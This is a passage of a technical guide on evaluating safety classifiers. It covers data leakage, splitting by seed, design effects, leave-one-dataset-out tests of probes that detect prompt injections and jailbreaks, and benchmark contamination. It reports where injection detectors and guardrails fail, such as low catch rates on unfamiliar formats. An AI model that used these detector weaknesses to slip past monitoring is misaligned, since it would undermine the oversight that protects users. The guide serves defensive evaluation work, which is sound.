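| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |

Boulila and colleagues mention only the fall from 0.96 to 0.67, which is the result for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, lost less than 0.03. XGBoost probably lost more because a more flexible classifier can memorise more of its training data, so it gains more when that data reappears in the test.

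A leak can change which classifier a developer chooses. The support vector machine scored 0.15 higher than logistic regression on the leaky split but 0.025 lower on the clean one.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because duplicating chunks before the split may also have put more posts from the rare categories into the test set, which can raise an average over categories. The leak came from chunks and exact copies rather than generated text, so the numbers don't carry over to generated prompts. But the scam company would be making the same mistake if it created its variants before splitting the data.

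### Other routes into training

Even a developer who keeps families together can leak test material. (Paraphrases of public benchmark prompts can also get in from outside, which is a separate problem.)

Shared examples are one route for leakage. Developers often include a few finished prompts in the generator's instructions to show what they want (few-shot prompting). If the company uses the same three examples with all 200 seeds, every prompt in the dataset is partly based on those three, and dividing the seeds doesn't fully separate training from testing. Eslamloo and Roy generated some of their pairs from two parents, and they dropped a pair from training if either parent was in the test set. The company could use one set of examples for training prompts and another for test prompts.

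The generator may also receive training prompts while it writes the test set. For example, a developer might paste in the training prompts and ask for different ones to avoid repeats. The results won't be copies, but their topics and phrasing will depend on the training data. The leakage would be worse if the developer asked for "more like these" to enlarge a test set that was too small.

*BabelSafe* (2026) presents a multilingual safety benchmark whose training and test prompts come from separate generation runs. This is only a partial safeguard against leakage, because both runs used the same safety rules and templates. The developers therefore compared each test prompt with the most similar training prompt under the same rule, and counted the two as near-duplicates only if they made substantively the same request in the same scenario.

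Test data can also influence a classifier even if none of it enters the training set. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and picks the one that scores best on 400 test prompts. If the versions' mistakes were independent, the winner would score about 92.8% on average by luck. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

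Test data can also leak through the choice of a classifier's threshold. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a system that screens for prompt injection, acknowledges that for some experiments the system's developers set the thresholds of outside classifiers on generated prompts that were also part of the data used to score those classifiers. Only a separate check set gave them a fully independent test.

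The rule also applies to anything a developer computes from the data, such as a similarity filter or a list of suspicious words. Hammad and Rababah selected passages using a list of 354 indicative words, which they derived from training posts alone. Boulila and colleagues chose between models using only validation data and kept the test set for final scores.

### Splitting the seeds before generating

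The remedy is to split the seeds before generating prompts. The company could set aside 40 of its 200 seeds for testing, half of them harmful, and then generate ten prompts from every seed. It would still have 1,600 training prompts and 400 test prompts, but all prompts from the same seed would be in the same split.

The company should also record each prompt's seed, any examples in the generator's instructions and, if the prompt is a rewrite, the earlier prompt. With complete records, it could generate the prompts first and split them by seed later. Splitting first is safer because the company can then keep the examples, filters and duplicate checks for the two splits separate from the start.

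Several projects from 2026 split their data in this way:

- *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt in the same set. Its developers also published checksums of the finished splits, so that anyone can detect a later change.
- *BanglaShield* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Bangla. Its developers gave translations and stylistic variants of a prompt the same group number, and kept each group together when they split 10,245 records.
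- Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied safety filters for image generators. They had an LLM rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, then kept each prompt and its five versions on the same side of the split.

Researchers also split data by source outside safety work. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of rewriting AI-edited text in a person's own style, pairs several edited versions of a paragraph with the same original. A random split by row would put some originals in both the training and test sets, so the researchers split by source paragraph instead.

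A clean split requires discarding some data. Boulila and colleagues divided the original posts first, then discarded every altered copy whose original fell in the validation or test set. This removed 33,759 copies, or 30% of them. Adding the remaining copies to the original training posts still raised the average F1 of a simple word-frequency classifier from 0.489 to 0.748.

If nobody recorded which prompts were derived from which, a developer can group prompts by similarity and assign each whole group to either training or test. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* reports 21,807 groups, formed by joining prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. This is better than a random split, but Boulila and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss many related prompts.

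Records also help only if someone uses them. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. A file created with the project's first version recorded that 100% of the test rows in one split used phrases that were also in training, but nobody acted on it until later. The company could avoid this by having its program stop whenever a family appears in both the training and test data.

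### How much evidence related prompts provide

After the company splits by seed, its 400 test prompts come from only 40 seeds. If the classifier gets one prompt wrong, it will probably get some of that prompt's relatives wrong too, because they ask for nearly the same thing. The 400 prompts therefore provide less evidence than 400 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

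design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results, right or wrong, on two prompts from the same family. If ρ is 0, prompts from the same family provide as much evidence as unrelated prompts. If ρ is 1, the classifier gets each family entirely right or entirely wrong, so ten prompts from one family provide no more evidence than one.

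Suppose that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is 400 / 5.5, or about 73. For a classifier that scores 90%, the usual 95% margin of error with 400 unrelated prompts is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample of 73, it is about 7 points. The margin is even wider for the true positive rate, which depends only on the 200 harmful prompts from 20 seeds. If that rate is 90%, the margin is about 10 points.

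Generating more prompts from the same seeds hardly helps:

| Test set | Number of prompts | Effective sample | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds, 1 prompt each | 40 | 40 | 9.3 points |
| 40 seeds, 10 prompts each | 400 | 73 | 6.9 points |
| 40 seeds, 100 prompts each | 4,000 | 79 | 6.6 points |
| 400 seeds, 1 prompt each | 400 | 400 | 2.9 points |

With ρ at 0.5, the effective sample from 40 seeds cannot exceed 80, however many prompts the generator writes. The company needs more seeds, which are the expensive part because people have to write them. Bayizere's project shows how far the row count can exceed the effective sample. Its program, which fills in templates and doesn't use an LLM, produced a million rows in 130 seconds. One of the project's test sets had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Bayizere's acceptance check, which counts distinct sentences instead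 of rows, returned no verdict on that set.

The company can estimate its margin without guessing ρ. It can draw 40 families at random from its test set, with repeats allowed, compute the accuracy on all their prompts, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin, though the estimate will be rough with only 40 families. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* applies this method, called a cluster bootstrap, to groups of near-copies. Eslamloo and Roy use it in an experiment where they tested each pair of versions once in each order.

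If the company can't write more seeds, it can use every seed for testing once. It would divide the 200 seeds into five groups of 40 and train five classifiers, each on four groups, then test each on the group left out. Eslamloo and Roy rotated their real bugs through five groups this way. If ρ is still 0.5, pooling the company's results from all 200 families would reduce the margin to about 3 points. However, the score would be an average over the five classifiers rather than a measure of the one the company puts into use.

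### What a seed-level split leaves in place

Seeds can be near-copies of one another. If two staff members each write a seed about a fake text message from a bank, and one seed goes into training and the other into the test set, the resulting prompts will be closely related even though they come from different seeds.

In *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation*, Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example. Their 725 profiles each list which of 172 symptoms go with a disease. The researchers split the profiles before generating any variants, but 91.0% of the test profiles still differed from a training profile by at most one symptom. Copying the diagnosis of the nearest training profile gave the correct answer 95.2% of the time.

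They then removed training profiles that had the same disease as a test profile and differed from it by at most one symptom. Accuracy for the copying method fell to 86.8%. Part of this drop may come from having less training data, since the step removed about 98 of 609 profiles.

Lists of symptoms leave much less room for variety than text does. After Boulila and colleagues split their data by original post, a word search matched only 0.4% of the test posts to training posts, and an embedding search matched 0.8%. Removing all the matched posts barely changed their main score. But their posts came from many Reddit users, and a few employees writing 200 seeds would probably repeat themselves more.

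The company can group similar seeds before it splits them, and assign each whole group to either training or test. It has to decide what counts as similar. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by LLMs, treats questions about the same person as related, because they share names and facts even when no question appears twice. The company might group all seeds about the same bank. If its groups become as broad as "romance scams", it will be running the harder test with a withheld category.

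Splitting by seed leaves the generator's style in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that has learned the generator's usual opening phrase will still score well.

Eslamloo and Roy's study shows that a test can still be open to a shortcut after the training and test data have been properly separated. In a second task, a classifier saw two versions of a piece of code and had to pick the buggy one. With all descendants of the test bugs removed from training, a fine-tuned CodeBERT model was right on 70.4% of the real pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter version scored 84.7%, with half credit for ties, because most fixes add code. On the 36 pairs where the fix added no code, CodeBERT was right only 54.2% of the time, close to guessing.

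In that study, the shortcut also worked on most of the real code. But a pattern in the generator's output might not appear in real scam requests at all, and no split of the company's 200 seeds would reveal that.

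## Testing on a source the classifier has never seen

Only test prompts from another source can reveal a shortcut that is present throughout a dataset. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a developer trains a classifier on all but one of several datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every dataset has been the test set.

Ordinary cross-validation also rotates the test data, as the scam company could with its five groups of seeds, but it mixes all the datasets before dividing them. With five groups, each contains about a fifth of every dataset, so the classifier has always trained on other prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, even if each seed family is kept in one group.

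### The gap on eighteen datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both tests on probes that detect attacks on LLMs. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful ones include direct requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections hidden in emails, code or the output of software tools. Fomin merged the smallest dataset with a closely related one, which left 17 to withhold in turn. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the user's message. These are the AUROCs for four language models:

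| Model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe misranked 4 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless examples from familiar datasets, and 88 in 1,000 from unseen ones. In a partial run on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it misranked 90 in 1,000 pairs from unseen datasets, so the larger model didn't help.

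Some of the drop may come from pooling the results. The figure for unseen datasets combines scores from 17 classifiers with different training data, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Results for single datasets avoid this problem. Six of the datasets come with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on them with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

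| Dataset | Rest of dataset in training | Whole dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps mean little, especially for Deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts. The large gaps are well beyond sampling error. Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On that dataset, the probe lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

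All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. A developer could recover part of the lost accuracy by choosing a threshold for each new source, but that requires labelled prompts from the source.

Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe, still tested on unseen datasets, with released guardrails at the same false positive rate. At 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of the hidden injections and LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, but LlamaGuard caught far more of the direct harmful requests (97.4% against 63.9%). At 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5% of the hidden injections, while another guardrail, PromptGuard 2, caught 37.3%. How a company ranks these classifiers would therefore depend on how many false alarms it can tolerate.

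### Human-written and machine-written sources

Fomin doesn't sort the datasets by who wrote them, but the origin of several is known. Enron consists of business emails, and *SafeThinker* (2026) describes Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, as human-written. The attacks in LLMail come from participants in an email-based injection challenge, according to *CourtGuard* (2025). Mosscap comes from a game that Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* announced for visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference. GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks in SafeGuard using a tree of attack categories. Programs assemble the prompts in BIPIA and InjecAgent by inserting attack text into emails, tables, code or a tool's output.

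| Dataset | Origin | Share harmful | Accuracy when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0% | 99.6% |
| Enron | People | 0% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | People | 100% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | People | 100% | 71.4% |
| InjecAgent | Program | 100% | 98.9% |
| SafeGuard | LLM (the attacks) | 30% | 96.7% |
| BIPIA | Program | 95% | 63.1% |

Accuracy didn't depend on whether people or machines wrote the dataset. The probe did very well on some datasets of each kind and badly on others. On BIPIA it did much worse than a classifier that flags everything, which would be right 95% of the time. Results also varied with the underlying model, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

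The experiment therefore measures the effect of a change in source in general. Every training set contained both generated and human prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moving from generated prompts to human ones, which is the change that matters most to the scam company.

### When the source gives away the label

Fomin suggests that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those 11, knowing which dataset a prompt came from is enough to know its label.

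Given the datasets' sizes and shares of harmful prompts, a classifier that knew only which dataset a prompt came from would be about 90% accurate if it always guessed that dataset's more common label. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of harmful prompts in its dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97, higher than the 0.912 that the real probe reached on unseen datasets.

It is also easy to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this for 18 datasets. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

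Fomin placed the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a secret password, before every Mosscap prompt and labelled them all harmful. A probe trained on Mosscap could therefore flag anything that follows this system prompt without using the player's message. HiddenLayer, which develops its own injection detector, describes Mosscap in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign prompts. If that's right, some of the probe's 99.5% accuracy on Mosscap came from flagging harmless messages.

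Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap. On five datasets with at least a small share of each class, Fomin still found an average gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2.

### Measuring dependence on one dataset

Ideally, each feature of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a single concept, such as role-play or email formatting. A linear classifier gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset i in turn, which gives a new weight w_j^(−i), and defined the feature's retention as

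r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Retention near 1 means the weight hardly changes whichever dataset is left out. Retention near 0 means most of the weight depends on one dataset, and a negative value means the feature counts toward the opposite label when that dataset is left out.

Suppose a classifier trains on datasets A, B and C, where C consists of attacks in emails, and a feature for email subject lines gets a weight of 2.0. Retraining without A gives the feature a weight of 1.9, without B 1.8, and without C 0.2. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, so the retention is 0.10. Subject lines predicted harm mainly because the attacks in C had them.

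Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama count depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look like real signs of an attack.

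But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is misleading. If only one dataset contained attempts to extract a password, a feature that detected those attempts perfectly would lose its weight when that dataset was left out. The measure detects dependence on a dataset, but someone still has to judge whether the feature would be useful elsewhere.

### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

If the 14 shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should raise the scores on unseen datasets. Fomin removed them, and the mean AUROC on datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features made up for the loss and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The remaining features may still have identified the dataset, or the probe may have failed for another reason, such as never having trained on the kind of attack in the withheld dataset.

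Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one below on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train a network to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
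| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The second is the most informative, because removing the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points). Fomin reads this as evidence that the dataset directions also carry information about whether a prompt is an attack, but not as proof of what causes the gap. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, so other settings might have worked better.

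### Withholding a whole category of attack

A withheld dataset may have close relatives in the training data. Leave-one-category-out testing removes these too, by withholding every dataset of the same kind at once. Fomin compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
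| Hidden injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

When a whole category was withheld from training instead of a single dataset, only direct harmful requests became much harder to catch. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations, so when only one was withheld, training on the other still helped. For the other attacks, the remaining datasets in the category had contributed little. The probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail when BIPIA and InjecAgent were withheld too.

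A score for a category can also hide large differences within it. When each dataset was withheld in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. A company that had tested only on AdvBench would have greatly overestimated how well the probe catches requests like those in HarmBench.

### Results from other studies

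Wang and colleagues, whose word-replacement test exposed shortcuts in probes, had already found large drops on unseen sources. They trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested them on others. The probes were nearly perfect on held-out prompts from their own datasets but caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench, and in some cases almost nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to superficial patterns more firmly than Fomin does. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 sources, caught more of both datasets on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. More sources may therefore help, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

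*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the comparison with 29 datasets and five types of probe. The simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation. On seven unseen datasets that contain both classes, the average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. At a false positive rate of 1%, the simplest probe caught 97.4% of attacks in cross-validation but an average of 38.9% on those seven datasets. The replication isn't independent, since it shares an author and many datasets with the original.

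*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides independent evidence from 15 released prompt injection detectors. PIGuard, the best detector on the BIPIA benchmark, caught 95.1% of the attacks there at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated.

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs whose format resembles that of their training data. PIGuard was trained on full BIPIA-style emails and tables. Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, but on nothing from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo or τ-bench. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Evidently, a classifier can do well on an unseen source if the format resembles that of its training data. However, Liu could inspect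 the training data of only two detectors, and the detectors also differ in size and design.

If format is the main problem, more varied training data might succeed where Fomin's remedies failed, since those all used the same prompts. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as longer conversations and as logs of AI agents at work. Fine-tuning a small guardrail model on all the versions raised its F1 by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, but hardly changed its results on ordinary prompts and responses. The original model was built for ordinary prompts and responses, so it had a lot of room to improve on the three benchmarks. The researchers also didn't withhold one dataset at a time.

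### Choosing the sources

The result of a leave-one-dataset-out test depends on which datasets are in the collection. Fomin's probe passed 98.0% of the harmless prompts in OpenOrca, a set of instructions for chatbots. In the larger study by David and colleagues, a linear probe on the same layer of the same model passed only 60.9%, though both the training procedure and the mix of datasets differed somewhat. All five of their probes flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, which contains only harmless conversations about using software tools, possibly because many of the tool conversations in the training data contained attacks.

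Related datasets make the gap look smaller than it would be on a new source. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all the duplicates were harmless. Withholding one dataset leaves copies of some of its prompts in the others, so the results on harmless prompts are probably a little too good. Unusual datasets can make the gap look larger if they are stranger than anything users would send.

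Some developers use fixed test sets from unseen sources instead of withholding each source in turn. They then need to train only one classifier, but the choice of test set matters even more. Withholding only SafeGuard from Fomin's collection would have shown a gap of about 1 point, while withholding only Jayavibhav would have shown a gap of 25. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a benchmark with several fixed tests. One combines harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, so the source predicts the label in the test as well, and a classifier could do well by telling the two styles apart.

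The company with the scam classifier has only one source, its own generator, so it can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test yet. It could have a model from another family write a second set of prompts, pay contractors to write a third, and take scam-related prompts from a public dataset as a fourth. Every source should include both harmful and harmless requests, or the source would again predict the label. The company should report the four results separately, because an average could hide a source on which the classifier fails. The contractors' prompts would be the most useful to withhold from training, because they are closest to what users type. But unlike a determined scammer, contractors won't rewrite a request after the classifier blocks it.

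## Published test prompts in the training data

The easiest place for the company with the scam classifier to get new test prompts is a public dataset. But anyone can download one, so its prompts, or rewordings of them, may already be in the data that trained the classifier or the language model underneath it. This problem is called benchmark contamination. The company can split its seeds to prevent leakage between its own seed families, but that doesn't prevent benchmark contamination, which comes from outside and often goes unnoticed.

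### How test prompts get into training

A developer may adapt prompts from a public benchmark for use in training data. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail for AI agents. They took some of their harmful tasks from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them for an agent with software tools. They tested the guardrail on other benchmarks, so the reuse doesn't affect their own results, but it would affect any later test of the guardrail on HarmBench.

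A generator can also reproduce published prompts that nobody gave it, because LLMs train on much of the public web. Yang, Chiang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a public coding benchmark. Some of these may be coincidences, since one asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, a standard exercise. Either way, a model trained on CodeAlpaca has been trained on reworded test problems.

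Memorised prompts can end up in a generated test set too. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write 50 prompts to test detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the LLM may have reproduced publicly known attacks, which may already be in a detector's training data.

Rewordings also enter fine-tuning data because developers build new datasets out of old ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which describes a guardrail for Russian and English, reports that its training data overlaps at least 21.3% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts and 27.1% of a Russian set of injection attacks. The guardrail missed 4 of the 4,417 Russian attacks. Removing the known overlap would barely change this result, because about 3,220 attacks would remain and the guardrail missed at most 4 of them. However, those remaining attacks may still overlap the training data, because the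 search compared texts only within one language and couldn't match a prompt with its translation.

A private test set doesn't solve the whole problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the remedy each one defeats:

- Direct: the test item is in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
- Derivative: the training data contains the material from which someone wrote the item.
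- Temporal: the training data contains the outcome that the item asks the model to predict.
- Distributional: the item is new, but its pattern is so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

Keeping the test set private prevents only one kind of contamination, the presence of published test prompts in the training data. If the scam company's staff wrote private test prompts from published reports of scams, the generator might have trained on the same reports. The generator's most frequent opening phrase would be a case of distributional contamination.

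The categories are hard to apply consistently, though. Two outside coders used them, along with other questions, to check what 29 documents disclosed about their evaluations. The coders' agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Four ways to search for overlap

A developer who has the training data can search it for test prompts. The simplest method is to look for long strings of text that appear in both. OpenAI used 13-word strings for GPT-3 and 50-character strings for GPT-4. This method is fast and finds exact copies of long texts, but it misses copies in which every few words differ.

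A search for matching 13-word sequences can also miss exact copies of short prompts, which matters for safety data because many harmful requests are a single sentence. "Write a text from a bank asking for a PIN" has only ten words. Unless the search handles short prompts separately, it will miss this one even if the training data contains it word for word.

MinHash is a fast way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts. A program breaks each text into short overlapping word sequences and turns every sequence into a number with a hash function, a fixed rule whose results look random. It then keeps only the smallest number for each text. If A and B are the two sets of sequences and h is the hash function, then

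P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = J(A, B)

The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the share of matching minimums estimates the similarity. With 128 functions, the standard error is at most about 0.04. MinHash makes it practical to compare very large numbers of texts, but it only measures shared wording. It also misses a test prompt inside a much longer text. When a 1,000-word conversation contains a copied 50-word prompt, the similarity between the prompt and the conversation is only about 0.05, far below a typical threshold of 0.8.

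Embedding similarity can catch rewordings, but someone has to choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues found that no single value suited every subject in MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The scam company would probably also get false matches at a low threshold, because requests for different scams are similar to one another.

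The fourth method uses embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test prompt, then uses an LLM to check whether any of them is a reworded version of the prompt. It misses reworded versions that the search doesn't retrieve, and its results depend on how the LLM's instructions define a duplicate.

Yang and colleagues compared three of these methods, leaving out MinHash. For each test they used 200 pairs of questions, half of them unrelated and half consisting of a question and its copy, rewording or translation. These are the F1 scores for questions on US history, where guessing would score 0.5:

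| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word sequences | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings plus an LLM judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Only the LLM judge worked in all three columns. The search for word sequences found no rewordings, and its score on exact copies implies about 45 false alarms among the 100 unrelated pairs. Multiple-choice questions often share answer options and stock phrases, which probably explains most of these false alarms.

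Methods for measuring overlap can disagree widely on real training data. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares one training dataset with AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, and reports an overlap of 0.25% using exact matching, 0% using 8-word sequences, 46.58% using embeddings, and 13.6% using embeddings with an LLM check. For a security benchmark and another dataset, the overlap was 33.4% using exact matching but only 13.5% using embeddings. An exact copy should also have a nearly identical embedding, so the two checks presumably compared different parts of the questions. A contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the developer measured it.

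### Guardrail papers that report no overlap

Sun and colleagues searched their training data for the tasks and tool descriptions in their two test benchmarks. They found no shared sequences of 10 or 13 words and concluded that their results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. The search makes verbatim copying unlikely. But GPT-5.4 had rewritten the training tasks, which would have broken up most long sequences, so the search is very weak evidence against reworded copies.

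To test how much their search can detect, Sun and colleagues could use it to look for the original HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts, since they know that rewritten versions are in their training data. If it found no overlap there either, finding none with the test benchmarks would not be evidence that the training data is free of reworded test prompts.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference about another guardrail for agents in *SafeMCP*. They report that 0.00% of the 13-word sequences in three test benchmarks appear in their training data, and take this as confirmation that there is no contamination. However, they built some of the training data with tools from two of the benchmarks, ToolEmu and AgentHarm. They disclose this and generated the tasks separately, so there is no sign that they copied test items. But the guardrail was still trained in the test environments,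 which gives it an advantage that a search for long sequences doesn't measure.

Their results on Agent-SafetyBench are better evidence that the guardrail generalises, because that benchmark's environments were not in the training data. The guardrail raised the average safety score there from 31.2% to 77.6%.

### How much rewordings can raise a score

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded test questions can inflate scores almost as much as training on exact copies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on a reworded version of the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. The same method raised CodeLlama 13B from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. This was a worst case, because in ordinary training such rewordings are a small part of a much larger dataset.

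Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried to measure the effect at a realistic rate. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

They first searched the training data of Olmo 3, an LLM whose developers publish that data. The search covered all the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. An LLM judged the closest matches for each test item and found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Both results could understate the amount of duplication, because the judge missed up to 30% of some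 kinds of duplicate.

Standard filters removed few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash and 13-word sequences | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues used their MBPP results to set a realistic rate of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for a given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items and used these 500 texts to replace ordinary examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. The other 125 items had no duplicates in training.

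After ten passes through the data, these were the gains over a model fine-tuned without the duplicates, in percentage points:

| Model | Items with duplicates in training | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The second column is more troubling because, if duplicates of some items also raise scores on the rest of the benchmark, a developer can't correct the score by deleting the items that have duplicates.

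The result for Olmo 3 is less certain than the other two. After five passes there was no difference on held-out items, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The overall share of duplicates was also high. Each item had a realistic number of them, but because all 125 items had duplicates, they made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

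Effects varied between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on duplicates of half a benchmark. Its accuracy on the other half of MuSR rose by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, most kinds of semantic duplicate made almost no difference, and one lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Accuracy rose by 7 points on the other half of MBPP, but also by 12 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, so the model may have become better at programming in general.

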